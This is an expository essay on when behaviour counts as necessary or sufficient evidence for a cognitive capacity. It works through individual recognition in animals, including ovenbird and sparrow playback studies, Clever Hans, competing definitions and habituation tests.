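# Behavioural tests for cognitive capacities: when behaviour is necessary or sufficient evidence of individual recognition

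## What a behavioural test is asked to prove

A cognitive capacity is an ability to process information in a certain way, such as counting or recognising a companion. Nobody can observe a capacity directly, so researchers usually rely on behavioural tests, in which they present chosen stimuli to an animal, a person or a machine and infer from the response whether the capacity is present. Psychologists and biologists have used such tests for more than a century, and they still disagree about what a pass or a fail proves.

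The ovenbird, a small songbird of North American forests, is a simple case. Males defend territories by singing, and each male has a constant song that differs from other males' in pitch, speed and detail. Weeden and Falls (1959), in *Differential Responses of Male Ovenbirds to Recorded Songs*, put a loudspeaker inside the territories of 14 males and played each male the songs of two neighbours and of two males from at least a third of a mile away, whom the resident had probably never heard. They counted the resident's songs in the five minutes before and the five minutes after. The count rose by about 9 songs on average after a neighbour's song and by about 16 after a stranger's. Residents also took less time to make their first sound when they heard a stranger, 28 seconds on average compared with 60 for a neighbour.

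Weeden and Falls concluded that ovenbirds recognise the songs of particular individuals, but what they observed was a difference between average responses. They also pointed out that animals respond less to a stimulus that is repeated persistently, and that the ovenbirds' weak reaction to neighbours might be an example. If repetition fully explains that reaction, the bird needs only to register that it has heard a song before, without connecting the song with any individual.

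Biologists distinguish discrimination, an observable difference in response to different individuals or classes, from recognition, the internal process of matching a perceived cue to stored information. In *Individual vocal recognition across taxa*, a review of the field, Carlson, Kelly and Couzin (2020) write that researchers can measure discrimination but not recognition, which is a mental process, though recordings of brain activity may give some insight into it. The playback experiment measured discrimination as evidence of recognition.

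### Necessary and sufficient behaviour

Two conditions would make that inference safe. A behaviour is *sufficient* for a capacity if only subjects with the capacity show it in the test, and *necessary* if all of them do. A subject either has the capacity or lacks it, and either passes or fails, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Has the capacity | Lacks the capacity |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the test** | Correct result | False positive: the behaviour is not sufficient |
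| **Fails the test** | False negative: the behaviour is not necessary | Correct result |

In the ovenbird experiment, a bird passes if it responds more strongly to strangers than to neighbours. A bird that merely tires of sounds it has heard often would also pass, giving a false positive. The test would give a false negative if a bird recognised its neighbour but attacked it as hard as it would a stranger.

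Some tests of song sparrows probably produced false negatives of this kind. Three studies had found that males discriminated weakly or not at all between neighbours and strangers. Stoddard, Beecher and colleagues (1990), in *Strong Neighbor-Stranger Discrimination in Song Sparrows*, noticed that the loudspeakers in those studies had stood inside the listener's territory, where a neighbour is also an intruder. They moved the speakers just across the boundary, and all eight males they tested spent more time near the stranger's song. Which behaviour is scored can matter as much as where the speaker is placed. When Niśkiewicz, Szymański and colleagues (2024), in *Neighbour–stranger discrimination in an African wood dove inhabiting equatorial rainforest*, tested 19 male doves, the males approached a stranger's song faster and stayed near it longer, but their own singing did not differ significantly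 between the two recordings, so a test that counted only songs would have missed the discrimination.

Neither condition implies the other, and each is easy to meet alone. Passing a test is trivially necessary if every subject passes, because no capable subject fails, and trivially sufficient if no subject passes, because no incapable subject does. A useful test has to do reasonably well on both, and improving it on one often makes it worse on the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* explains that requiring more evidence to accept a hypothesis produces more false negatives and requiring less produces more false positives, so the right amount depends partly on which error does more harm. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues on these grounds that scientists whose findings will shape animal welfare policy should adjust their standards to how morally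 serious an error would be.

Strictly, a single counterexample is enough to show that a behaviour is not sufficient, or not necessary. Few real tests survive that standard, but a test can fall short of it and still provide good evidence. How good depends on how much more often capable subjects pass than incapable ones:

odds of the capacity after a pass = odds before × P(pass | capacity) ÷ P(pass | no capacity)

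Suppose that 90% of capable subjects pass a test and 30% of incapable ones do too. A pass then triples the odds that a subject has the capacity, so even odds become three to one. A fail multiplies the odds by 0.1 ÷ 0.7, or one seventh, so this test is better at ruling the capacity out than at establishing it. For animals, nobody knows the two percentages, because measuring them would require a group of subjects whose capacities researchers had already determined by some other means.

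### Clever Hans

The best-known false positive in the study of animal minds is Hans, a horse exhibited in the early 1900s by Wilhelm von Osten, a German schoolteacher. Hans appeared to add, spell, read the calendar and identify musical notes, mostly by tapping out answers with a hoof. A commission examined him in September 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran the controlled experiments that he describes in *Clever Hans*.

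Pfungst reasoned that if nobody present knew the answer to a question, a correct reply could come only from the horse's own thinking. He alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which he did not, so that fatigue or strange surroundings could not explain a difference between them. When shown a number on a card, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials when the questioner did not. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the two men repeated the problems knowing the totals, he got 29 of 31.

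So the horse depended on something the questioner supplied. Pfungst fitted large blinders and found that Hans answered correctly in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he certainly could not. Von Osten had first provided smaller blinders, and Hans, who strained to see the questioner, could perhaps peer past them. In many of those trials the observers could not tell whether he had done so, and Hans answered correctly in 72% of these doubtful trials. Several observers had counted them as blind trials and wrongly concluded that the horse needed no visual signs.

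Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, a questioner leaned slightly forward to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the expected number, the questioner's head involuntarily gave a tiny upward jerk, and Hans stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4, stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, and got 14. Hans also began tapping when someone stooped to write a note without asking a question.

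Correct tapping was thus not sufficient evidence of arithmetic. Hans did have an impressive ability to respond to movements that onlookers missed even when they watched closely. Pfungst also declared that Hans could neither read nor count, but his trials support that claim less firmly than they support the discovery of the cue. A horse with a modest sense of number might have failed the same trials if it had learned over years of training that watching the questioner's head earned carrots. Pfungst did prove that the cue accounted for Hans's successes, so arithmetic was not needed to explain them.

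The episode also shows why the commission's 1904 verdict was such weak evidence. Its members had ruled out the training tricks they knew about, but they had not thought to test the strongest rival to arithmetic as an explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Julian Reiss holds that a hypothesis gains support as researchers eliminate its rivals, and that it gains more from the elimination of a compelling rival than a feeble one.

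### Performance and competence

Psychologists describe both kinds of error with two terms from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the actual use of that language. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker with no memory limits, distractions or slips. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, but a person who abandons a sentence halfway still knows the grammar. Linguists, like children learning to talk, have to infer the underlying rules from this speech. Chomsky treated behaviour as evidence about a mental reality, but denied that it could be the subject matter of linguistics. He also doubted that asking speakers would solve the problem, because they are mostly unaware of the rules they follow and may describe their own competence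 wrongly.

Outside linguistics, the words are used more broadly. Performance is what a subject does in a test, and competence is the underlying capacity. A subject can do well without the capacity or do badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, illustrate this with one student who does well by cheating and another who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. Hans was like the cheat, although he did not intend to deceive anyone. Domestic dogs have been more like the anxious student. Early studies concluded that dogs could not keep track of a hidden object, but according to Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, the dogs were following the container used to move the object, and later studies with other measures suggest that they do have the ability. Voudouris and colleagues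 warn that researchers can easily make the same two mistakes when they give psychological tests to AI systems.

The distinction alone does not show which mistake has occurred in a given case. Anyone who claims that an animal has a capacity despite failing a test needs independent evidence that something interfered with its performance. Stoddard and colleagues had such evidence once they moved their speakers. Without it, any claim that an animal has a capacity could be defended against any failed test.

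### Agents whose rules can be read

A model agent is a simulated or artificial agent that researchers use to study how a behaviour could come about. Researchers can inspect its internal rules, so for a simple model agent, a programmer can establish separately whether it passes the test and whether it has the capacity, then put it in the right cell of the table. A biologist testing an ovenbird can see whether the bird passes but has to infer whether it has the capacity.

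A program could count how often it has heard each song and respond more weakly as the count rises. In Weeden and Falls's experiment, it would respond weakly to neighbours and strongly to strangers, much as the ovenbirds did. It would store only these counts, with no record of the singer, where the singer lives or how it behaved last week. The ovenbirds' pattern of response therefore does not require such a record. The program does not show how ovenbirds produce the pattern, because they may use a different mechanism.

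Inspecting a system's mechanism also settles cases that behavioural tests may miss. Millière and Rathkopf contrast a system that has memorised a giant table of sums with one that has learned a general method of addition. Both answer every sum in the table correctly, so a behavioural test cannot distinguish them unless it includes a sum outside the table. Inspection reveals the difference at once, provided that someone can interpret the mechanism, which is much easier for a twenty-line program than for a large neural network.

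### The meaning of the word and the evidence for the thing

Two biologists can read the tallying program's rules and still disagree about whether it recognises its neighbours. One might say it does, since it matches each song to a stored entry and each entry corresponds to one bird. The other might reply that it identifies songs but doesn't represent the singer at all. They agree about every line of the code but not about what "recognise" means, so no further experiment on the program will settle the question.

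Two biologists who share a definition can also disagree, for instance about whether the ovenbird stores anything about its neighbours besides the sound of their songs. That is a question of evidence, which a better experiment might answer. Researchers often confuse questions of evidence with questions of definition. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the psychologist Amanda Seed and colleagues, who observe that scientists often define "complex cognition" by exclusion, as whatever produces flexible behaviour that simple conditioning or a hardwired routine cannot easily explain. This makes ruling out rival explanations, a standard of evidence, part of the definition. An animal could then lose its complex cognition without changing, because a theorist found a way to explain its behaviour by conditioning.

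Defining a capacity as whatever enables a subject to pass the test has the opposite fault. It makes the behaviour necessary and sufficient by definition, but a pass then establishes only that the subject passed, and a biologist learns nothing new from it about what goes on in the bird.

Individual recognition, the recognition of another as one particular individual, is a good example for working through these problems. It requires no language or chain of reasoning, and a programmer can build simple versions of it and of its imitations. Biologists have also studied it heavily. The experiments that Carlson and colleagues tabulate cover species from bullfrogs and penguins to starlings and crows, and new playback studies continue to appear, such as *Vocal Complexity Constrains the Dear Enemy Effect*, which compares two species of tit. Yet biologists still disagree about what qualifies. Some require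 only that an animal tell one individual from all others, while others require it to tell several apart. Carlson and colleagues list the ovenbird as having individual vocal recognition in the less demanding sense because males respond more aggressively to strangers than to neighbours, but this result does not meet the stricter standard.

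## How ethologists define individual recognition

Ethologists mostly accept the distinction that Carlson and colleagues draw between recognition and discrimination, but they agree much less about what has to happen inside an animal when it recognises another. For example, they disagree about whether a ground squirrel that accepts any pup it finds in its burrow recognises its young. The same animal can also meet one published definition of *individual* recognition but not another.

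### Cue, template and response

Most biologists divide a recognition system into three components. One animal produces a cue, such as a song or an odour. Another perceives the cue and compares it with a template, an internal representation of such cues that it has inherited or learned. The perceiver then acts, or does nothing, depending on how well the two match. *What Drives Diversity in Social Recognition Mechanisms?* (Tumulty and Sheehan, 2020) defines recognition as the middle step, which occurs when the perceived cue matches the template. In the ovenbird experiment, Weeden and Falls controlled the cue by choosing the recordings and measured the action by counting songs, but they had to infer the template.

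A match does not dictate an action. Liebert and Starks (2004), in *The action component of recognition systems*, explain the link with a 1989 model by the biologist Hudson Reeve, in which an animal can either accept or reject whomever it meets. Let *d* be the dissimilarity between cue and template, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *t* be the animal's threshold:

accept if *d* < *t*; reject if *d* > *t*

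Suppose an animal's relatives mostly score around 0.2 and outsiders around 0.6, with some overlap. If the threshold is high, the animal accepts outsiders, and if it is low, the animal rejects relatives. The best threshold depends on how harmful each mistake is and how often the animal meets each kind of visitor. If rejecting a relative would be disastrous and accepting an outsider nearly harmless, the best policy may be to accept everyone. The animal could still perceive the difference between 0.2 and 0.6, but an observer would see no discrimination. Mateo (2004) accordingly writes in *Recognition systems and biological organization* that discrimination "is not an inevitable result of social recognition".

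In this literature, saying that an animal recognises something is a fairly modest claim, because recognition does not require awareness. Mateo says so explicitly when she defines social recognition as a cognitive process, and Liebert and Starks apply the same scheme to the immune system, where the template is a receptor that fits a particular molecule.

For Mateo, recognition need not involve a cue from the animal being recognised. Belding's ground squirrels give birth in burrows that other litters do not share. When researchers placed unrelated pups at the burrow entrance, mothers readily took them in until their own young were about 25 days old, which is when the litter comes above ground and starts to mix with others. Before that age, location alone reliably indicates which pups are a mother's own. Mateo counts this as recognition from context, though she reports that other biologists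 reject the label because the mother responds to a place. She thinks the critics partly confuse the process with its outcome, since under natural conditions a mother who accepts every pup in her burrow will accept only her own. That is a good defence of calling the behaviour kin recognition, but it does not establish individual recognition, because a mother could follow this rule without storing anything about any particular pup.

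### Classes and individuals

In class-level recognition, an animal recognises another as a member of a class, such as neighbour or offspring, without telling the members of the class apart. Tumulty and Sheehan give the example of a parent that cares for all its offspring equally. They report that biologists commonly define individual recognition as the ability to discriminate between individuals even within a class, though they add that definitions vary.

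Part of the difficulty is that membership in some classes depends on which animal is doing the classifying. Tumulty and Sheehan call these classes egocentric, and their examples include "my neighbour", "my mate" and "my offspring". One cardinal's neighbour is another cardinal's stranger, so no colour or song could mark a bird as a neighbour to every other bird. Male cardinals, however, are red to all other cardinals, so a cardinal could inherit a template for "male". Tumulty and Sheehan conclude that a territory owner has to learn the distinctive traits of the particular animals next door and associate those traits with the category "neighbour".

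Recognising a neighbour therefore involves similar behaviour to recognising a male, but similar learning to individual recognition. Paul Sherman and colleagues allowed for this in 1997, according to *No evidence for individual recognition in threespine or ninespine sticklebacks*. In their account, an animal can recognise a class by matching others to an internal template for it, as a cardinal might do with red plumage. It can also "learn the signaller's individually distinctive characteristics", as quoted in *How do goats "read" 2D-images of familiar and unfamiliar conspecifics?*, and associate these with information about the class. A sparrow would do this if it learned five neighbours' songs and associated each with the same fact, that the singer is harmless.

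That sparrow does not meet the standard for individual recognition that Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale set in their 2007 review, *Individual recognition: it is good to be different*. They require the animal to associate another's distinctive characteristics with information specific to that individual, such as that it won the last fight. In a 2008 letter to *Trends in Ecology & Evolution*, *"True" and "untrue" individual recognition*, Steiger and Müller suggested a less restrictive definition that would also include recognising familiar animals. Tibbetts, Michael Sheehan and Dale replied in the same journal that year with *A testable definition of individual recognition*, which kept the stricter requirement.

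The looser usage has some merit, because a sparrow that remembers five songs already has most of the perceptual ability that the stricter definition requires. Whether it also stores different facts about the five singers may depend only on whether they have behaved differently. If all five have kept to their own side of the boundary, the sparrow has no differences in behaviour to remember. The stricter usage has the advantage of a clear test, in which a biologist takes two members of the same class and checks whether the subject associates different things with each.

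Biologists still use "individual recognition" both for telling particular individuals apart and for telling familiar animals from strangers. Kohda, Sogawa and Sowersby (2024), in *The ability of teleost fishes to recognize individual faces*, review work on the daffodil cichlid, a territorial fish. In one experiment, cichlids spent less time watching pictures with a familiar neighbour's face than pictures with a stranger's face, even when the experimenters had put the face on another fish's body. Kohda and colleagues classify this as class-level recognition. They reserve "true individual recognition" for a later experiment in which the fish told the faces of two familiar neighbours apart, and they say the literature often confuses the two. A year later, *Individual recognition in a jumping spider (Phidippus regius)* used the term for spiders that approached a novel spider more closely than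 one they had repeatedly met. By Kohda and colleagues' standard, this is evidence that the spiders can tell familiar spiders from unfamiliar ones.

Even telling two neighbours apart does not quite meet Tibbetts and Dale's definition, because a fish could see that two faces differ without associating anything else with either one. Thom and Hurst (2004), in *Individual recognition by scent*, make this point about rodents, which can detect extremely small differences between odours. Some of those differences reflect diet or health, so an animal that notices one has not necessarily identified an individual.

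### One individual or several

Carlson and colleagues draw another distinction, between *singular* and *multiple* recognition. In singular recognition, an animal tells one individual apart from all others. Kittiwakes, a kind of gull, do this when they respond more to their mate's call than to the calls of neighbours or strangers. In multiple recognition, an animal tells several individuals apart from one another, as starlings did when researchers trained them to distinguish other starlings' songs. Thom and Hurst accept only the more demanding kind, holding that individual recognition requires an animal to identify a number of others uniquely. In their view, every other characteristic, such as sex, rank or familiarity, defines a class that may contain more than one animal.

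The singular category is looser in practice than its definition suggests. Carlson and colleagues place the ovenbird in it, although each resident heard two neighbours and the comparison with strangers does not single out one bird. Their review classes recognition in pallid bats, which respond more to familiar callers than to unfamiliar ones, as "other", although the two results have much the same form. The number of species counted as recognising individuals therefore depends on which label the neighbour experiments receive.

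Haven Wiley's *Specificity and multiplicity in the recognition of individuals* (2013) describes recognition by two properties rather than as present or absent. In Wiley's account, an animal recognises others by sorting them into sets and associating the sets with different responses. *Specificity* concerns how many individuals a set contains, and is highest when a set contains only one. *Multiplicity* is the number of sets.

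The table shows five ways to sort twelve birds that a resident bird hears equally often, four of them neighbours and eight strangers. The last column gives the average information each sorting provides about who is calling, calculated by summing *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over all sets, where *p* is the fraction of the twelve birds in a set.

| How the resident sorts the twelve | Size of the smallest set (specificity) | Number of sets (multiplicity) | Information |
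|---|---|---|---|
| One neighbour; the other eleven | 1 | 2 | 0.41 bits |
| Four neighbours together; eight strangers | 4 | 2 | 0.92 bits |
| Each neighbour separately; eight strangers | 1 | 5 | 1.58 bits |
| Four classes by age and sex, three birds in each | 3 | 4 | 2 bits |
| Every bird separately | 1 | 12 | 3.58 bits |

Singular recognition requires one category that contains only one individual, and multiple recognition requires several such categories. A bird that sorts callers by age and sex recognises no individual, yet it can get more information about a caller than a bird that recognises each of its neighbours. How much an animal can tell about others is therefore a poor measure of whether it recognises them as individuals.

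### Three hard cases

These definitions give the same result in easy cases, such as an animal that knows every member of its group and treats each one differently, but different results when an animal does only some of this. Suppose a swallow feeds its three chicks equally and refuses to feed any others, and a male frog knows the call of his only neighbour. Suppose also that a gull sees the same ten people on a pier every day and flees only from a man with a mohawk who once threw a stone at it. The gull responds only to the hairstyle, and would flee from anyone else who had it.

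| What the definition requires | Swallow | Frog | Gull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctive cues, linked to information about that individual | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Distinctive cues, even if linked only to a class | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One animal told from all others (singular) | Disputable | Yes | Yes |
| Several animals told from one another (multiple) | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Cues that belong to one individual and no other | Depends on the calls | Depends on the call | No |
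| Specificity; multiplicity | 3; 2 | 1; 2 | 1; 2 |

Steiger and Müller disagree with Tibbetts and Dale about the swallow. In *Signature Systems and Kin Recognition*, Beecher (1982) describes how a parent could learn the identifying cues, or "signatures", of its young while they are still in the nest, where their location shows whose they are, and later recognise them by signature when they have mixed with others. A parent with three chicks may remember three separate signatures that all lead to the same response. It might even be able to tell the chicks apart but have no reason to treat them differently, so its behaviour cannot rule out multiple recognition. Carlson and colleagues list cliff swallow parents as an example of singular recognition because they respond preferentially to their own chicks' calls. But singular recognition is defined for one animal, and a parent with three chicks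 picks out three.

The frog's class has only one member, so he would behave the same way whether he had stored information about that particular frog or about "the neighbour". A biologist could find out which by waiting for another frog to move in. If the resident then came to treat the two differently, he would meet the demanding definitions, though his way of learning calls might not have changed. This is a problem if individual recognition is supposed to be a capacity, because the frog may have been able to recognise several neighbours even when he had only one. Tumulty and Sheehan think that real bullfrogs probably do discriminate between several neighbours, by habituating to each one's call and location.

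The gull meets most definitions of individual recognition, because the man is the only person on the pier with a mohawk and the gull has learned something about him. *Predator or provider?*, a paper on how wild animals respond to people, sets a stricter standard, under which "true" individual recognition requires cues that the animal associates with only one individual. According to the paper, no known experiment on free-living wild animals meets this standard. Mockingbirds and brown skuas have responded selectively to particular people, but they may have been reacting to a feature that another person could share, such as a hairstyle, or one that would have had the same effect if the experimenters had presented it alone.

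Thom and Hurst are more tolerant. They argue that a cue rarely has to be unique in the whole species, because most members never meet, and that a recognition system can work well despite occasional errors. They still expect the cue to vary a lot between individuals, stay fairly stable over time and remain distinguishable from signs of passing conditions such as health or mood. By these criteria, a mohawk on a quiet pier is a reasonably distinctive cue but a very unstable one.

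Burying beetles show that animals in nature can mistake one individual for another that has the same cue. A male and a female raise their brood together on a carcass and drive off intruders, so each has to distinguish its mate from other beetles. According to Scott, in *Hormonally-Mediated Cues for Mate Recognition by Burying Beetles*, a beetle appears to compare an intruder's hormonal state with a template based on its mate's, and beetles accepted unknown individuals that were at the same reproductive stage. "My mate" is an egocentric category, and Tumulty and Sheehan argue that no shared trait can mark such a category. The beetles nonetheless manage with a shared trait, presumably because a second beetle in the same condition seldom turns up at the same carcass. Carlson and colleagues describe a hypothesis that would explain this, namely that species evolve only as much recognition as they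 need because more elaborate systems take time and energy.

However, Steiger and Müller (2010), in *From class-specific to individual discrimination*, reported that partners in one beetle species switched from discriminating by class to discriminating between individuals as the risk changed. They attribute this switch to a shift in the acceptance threshold. A biologist who tested the species at only one level of risk could therefore have put it in either category.

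### More than a unique set of features

If the gull learned the man's height, walk and voice as well as his hairstyle, each added feature would make it less likely that another man matched. Thom and Hurst note that in a small population, even an animal's sex, familiarity, age and dominance status could together be enough to assign it an approximate identity. If each of these has two values, there are sixteen combinations, so an animal could sometimes pick out the right individual by perceiving only the classes that individual belongs to.

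In *Recognizing Specificity and Social Cognition*, László Tarnay and Tamás Pólya argue that no number of features is enough for individual recognition. Even if a set of features fits only one individual, they say, this is an accident of which others are around. They imagine a bird that leaves the nest and later returns. If the bird that stayed behind compares the arrival with a stored pattern, it will give the same welcome to a stranger that fits the pattern equally well. In their view, genuine recognition means keeping track of the same individual from one context to another. They propose that animals do this without consulting a stored pattern, by becoming directly attuned to some physical part of the individual, such as its smell, voice or face.

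The argument about the returning bird is sound, but the proposed solution has the same problem. A smell can tie recognition to one animal only if no other animal seems to smell the same, and that is also a matter of chance. Nevison, Barnard and colleagues (2001), in *Effects of inbreeding and social status on individual recognition in mice*, report that mice from highly inbred strains cannot distinguish one another's volatile urinary odours when they live under identical conditions. People also mistake one identical twin for the other. If individual recognition required telling an animal from a perfect double, no animal would have it, and neither would humans, so such a strict definition would be of little use to biologists.

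Still, the gull differs from a person who mistakes one twin for the other. The person connects many facts about the twin with a single human being, who continues to exist when out of sight and cannot be in two places at once. People also use what they know about causes to decide whether something is the same object they saw before, especially when its appearance has changed or similar objects are nearby. An animal could have some of these abilities without others, and experiments can test for them separately.

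Bullock and Johnston (2001), in *Individual recognition by use of odours in golden hamsters*, tested whether male hamsters connect different odours from the same female. They let males become familiar with two females, then exposed the males to one odour from one of the females, such as her flank gland scent, until they habituated to it. They then tested whether the males also showed less interest in a different odour from the same female. *Individual Recognition in Domestic Cattle (Bos taurus)* summarises the hamster research: males that have met an individual treat odours from various parts of its body as belonging together, while inexperienced males treat each odour as if it came from a different individual. Since the odours differ, a male cannot connect them by comparing them and has to rely on having met the female. The gull recognises only a haircut, so it has no second cue to connect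 with it.

Meerkats may partly understand that an individual can be in only one place at a time. In an experiment that Carlson and colleagues list, meerkats responded differently when one group member's calls came from two locations than when two members' calls did. Only the second situation is likely in real life. The meerkats might have noticed only that the same voice from two directions sounds odd, which requires no notion of an individual. Still, the result is hard to explain if meerkats recognise only classes, because both situations involve the same class of caller in the same two places.

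On this view, recognising an individual involves recognising a unique set of features and also connecting various features and past events with one continuing animal. The difference between this and recognising the features alone is one of degree, which may be why biologists have found it so hard to agree on where to draw the line.

### Discrimination or an inner process

Several of these definitions mention both an inner process and a response, and how they combine the two affects what a test can prove. Carlson and colleagues call recognition a mental process, but they also describe individual recognition as "responding to another as a unique entity". *No evidence for individual recognition in threespine or ninespine sticklebacks* requires that the animal perceive cues distinct to an individual, match them to a template that represents that individual, and consequently behave towards it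 in a distinct way. Distinct behaviour is therefore necessary by definition but not sufficient, because the animal might lack the right template.

A biologist could go further and define recognition simply as discrimination. If the definition specified which response counts, passing the test would be both necessary and sufficient for recognition by definition. If any difference in response counts, including a change in heart rate, a pass is still sufficient, but a failure on one measure does little to rule out recognition. The African wood doves, for example, would fail on singing but pass on approach.

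Two laboratories can apply the behavioural definition to a wasp, a fish or a monkey and reach the same answer without first agreeing on a theory of memory. The definition also suits many of the questions that ecologists ask. Mateo notes that it is an animal's actions that help or harm its survival and reproduction. A biologist who wants to know whether neighbours save energy by fighting less needs to know how they treat each other, but not what they remember.

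A purely behavioural definition of recognition causes problems when behaviour changes for reasons unrelated to memory. Skylarks respond more aggressively to strangers than to neighbours only in the breeding season, so by this definition they stop recognising their neighbours every year when breeding ends. Carlson and colleagues consider it possible that the birds know their neighbours all along and have no reason to show it when they have nothing to defend. Someone who equates recognition with a difference in aggression cannot state this hypothesis. Carlson and colleagues suggest testing it with methods that depend less on the bird's motivation.

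If recognition is an inner process, the hypothesis makes sense, and so do the questions about the frog's second neighbour and the gull's second mohawk. An inner process can also explain behaviour, whereas a restatement of the behaviour cannot. A swallow that remembers three signatures and a swallow that follows the rule "feed whatever is in my nest" behave alike until somebody moves a chick. A biologist who knows which process each bird uses can predict what it will do then.

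Under this definition, no observation of behaviour can show by itself that an animal recognises individuals. Whether passing a test is necessary or sufficient evidence is an empirical question, which needs a separate answer for each test and often for each species. Biologists also have to say which inner process they mean, because testing whether a swallow remembers three separate signatures requires a different experiment from testing whether it remembers one template for the whole brood.

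## What passing a recognition test shows

An animal can pass a test of individual recognition without recognising any individuals. It may have noticed only that a sound or picture was familiar, came from an expected place, or belonged to a class, such as males or high-ranking animals. Each of the main tests rules out some of these simpler explanations but not others.

### Neighbours at the right and wrong borders

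In the survey by Carlson and colleagues, territory owners of about twenty species passed the test that Weeden and Falls used on ovenbirds, by responding more strongly to strangers than to neighbours.

White-throated sparrows show how familiarity alone could produce this result. Brooks and Falls (1975), in *Individual recognition by song in white-throated sparrows*, played territorial males the songs of a neighbour and of strangers, all from the boundary with that neighbour. The males responded more strongly to strangers. In a second set of playbacks three weeks later, the response to neighbours had weakened, while the response to strangers had not changed. Habituation, the gradual loss of response to a repeated harmless stimulus, would have this effect, since the males had kept hearing their neighbours during those weeks.

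The males responded at an intermediate level to recordings of their own songs. If their response depended only on how often they had heard each song, it should have been weakest to their own, since a bird presumably hears its own song more than any other. This is only mild evidence against habituation, because a song may sound different to the bird singing it than it does from a loudspeaker at the border.

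The location of the songs could not explain the sparrows' behaviour, because neighbours' and strangers' songs came from the same spot. Location could explain a pass if an experiment played the neighbour's song from his usual side and the stranger's from somewhere else. For example, if the neighbour lived to the north, a territory owner that had learned to ignore all singing from that direction would pass without comparing the songs.

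In a companion paper, Falls and Brooks moved the loudspeaker so that a neighbour's song came from the wrong border. The table lists how territory owners should respond, depending on what they have learned.

| What the owner has learned | Neighbour, usual border | Neighbour, wrong border | Stranger, usual border |
|---|---|---|---|
| To ignore songs it has often heard | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| To ignore any song from that border | Weak | Strong | Weak |
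| To ignore that song from that border | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Who is singing, and where he lives | Weak | Strong | Strong |

According to Carlson and colleagues, the sparrows responded more aggressively to strangers, and to neighbours in an unexpected location, than to neighbours in their expected location. This excludes the explanations in the top two rows, but the bottom two predict identical behaviour. A sparrow might realise that a particular neighbour has left his territory, or it might simply have habituated to one combination of sound and direction and be reacting to a new one.

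Researchers repeatedly played a synthetic call to a territorial male bullfrog from one location, which gave him an artificial neighbour. They then played that call and an unfamiliar one from both the old location and a new one. The frogs responded less aggressively to the familiar call at both locations. They had therefore learned something about the call itself, independently of where it came from, but a frog that merely habituates to familiar calls would behave the same way. A sparrow's strong reaction to a displaced neighbour and a bullfrog's weak one can both count as passing because they rule out different explanations.

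The bullfrog experiment also suggests that passing a neighbour test requires little. The "neighbour" was a loudspeaker that the frog had never fought, and repetition was enough to make him tolerate it. Bee and Gerhardt, in *Getting to Know You*, treat habituation as a possible mechanism of neighbour recognition, since a frog could learn both the distinctive properties of a neighbour's call and its usual location this way. Other researchers treat habituation as a rival explanation that they must rule out before claiming recognition. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because habituation is enough if recognition requires only a learned template of one animal's call, but not if it requires information about the caller.

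Richards was able to exclude habituation because some male rufous-sided towhees had accidentally learned phrases resembling the song of another species, the Carolina wren. Three of about 50 males recorded in North Carolina sang such phrases. In *Recognition of Neighbors by Associative Learning in Rufous-sided Towhees*, Richards reasoned that habituation should make an imitator's neighbours respond less to its unusual song than distant towhees would. In 1977 Richards played one imitator's song inside the territories of its four neighbours and of four towhees at least 750 metres away. Each bird scored 1 point for a call, 2 for a song and 8 for a flight near the loudspeaker, minus its score for activity before the playback.

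| Listeners | Mean response to the imitator's song | Mean response to normal towhee song |
|---|---|---|
| Four neighbours | 86 | 97 |
| Four distant towhees | 28 | 133 |

Familiarity had made the neighbours respond more strongly, the opposite of habituation. Richards concluded that they had learned to associate the strange song with a rival. However, the normal song used for comparison came from a distant towhee, and the neighbours responded about equally to that stranger and to the imitator. They may have learned only that the wren-like song belonged to a towhee, which is class-level recognition. The experiment also used only one imitator, so it cannot show whether the neighbours would have told two such birds apart.

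### Habituation and recovery

Researchers can also use habituation to test recognition. They play one individual's calls until the subject stops responding, then play a call from another individual. The subject passes if it responds again. Carlson and colleagues explain that this method needs no training and is easier to use in the wild than tests that require it. It also works when the subject has no reason to treat the two callers differently. Peahens have passed with alarm calls, and noisy miners, Australian birds that live in large social groups, have passed with the calls they use to recruit one another.

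If a subject that has habituated to one caller responds again when the caller changes, it had not grown tired or stopped attending to the loudspeaker. But it might respond to any audible change, such as one caused by the caller being more excited or nearer the microphone. To rule this out, researchers can habituate the subject to several different calls from one individual, then play a new call from that individual as a control. If the subject ignores the control but responds to the second caller, it is grouping the calls by caller.

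A subject could tell two callers apart without knowing anything about either one. Calls from the same individual tend to resemble each other, so the subject could group them by sound alone. The noisy miners also distinguished between unfamiliar birds, which they could not have learned anything about before the experiment. Dogs likewise told apart the voices of unfamiliar people of the same sex. These results establish that the animals can hear the difference between individuals. Recognising others by voice requires that ability, but an animal might have it and still not remember any of them the next day.

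Habituation is better evidence of individual recognition when researchers change the cue but keep the individual the same, because the subject then cannot rely on resemblance between the cues. Bullock and Johnston did this with the odours of female hamsters.

### Trained discrimination

An animal may perceive a difference but have no reason to act on it, so some researchers give it a reason by offering food. In a go/no-go test, the animal earns a reward for responding to one kind of stimulus and for holding back from another. In a discrimination task, it chooses between two or more responses, such as pecking different buttons. Carlson and colleagues consider these methods powerful for testing whether an animal can distinguish particular individuals, but point out that they show what an animal *can* do, which may differ from what it does in ordinary life.

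A subject can pass a recognition test without recognising anyone by memorising the training stimuli. When it learns to choose one photograph over another, it may be responding to a shadow or a patch of background. Researchers therefore test whether the learning transfers to new images or recordings of the same individuals.

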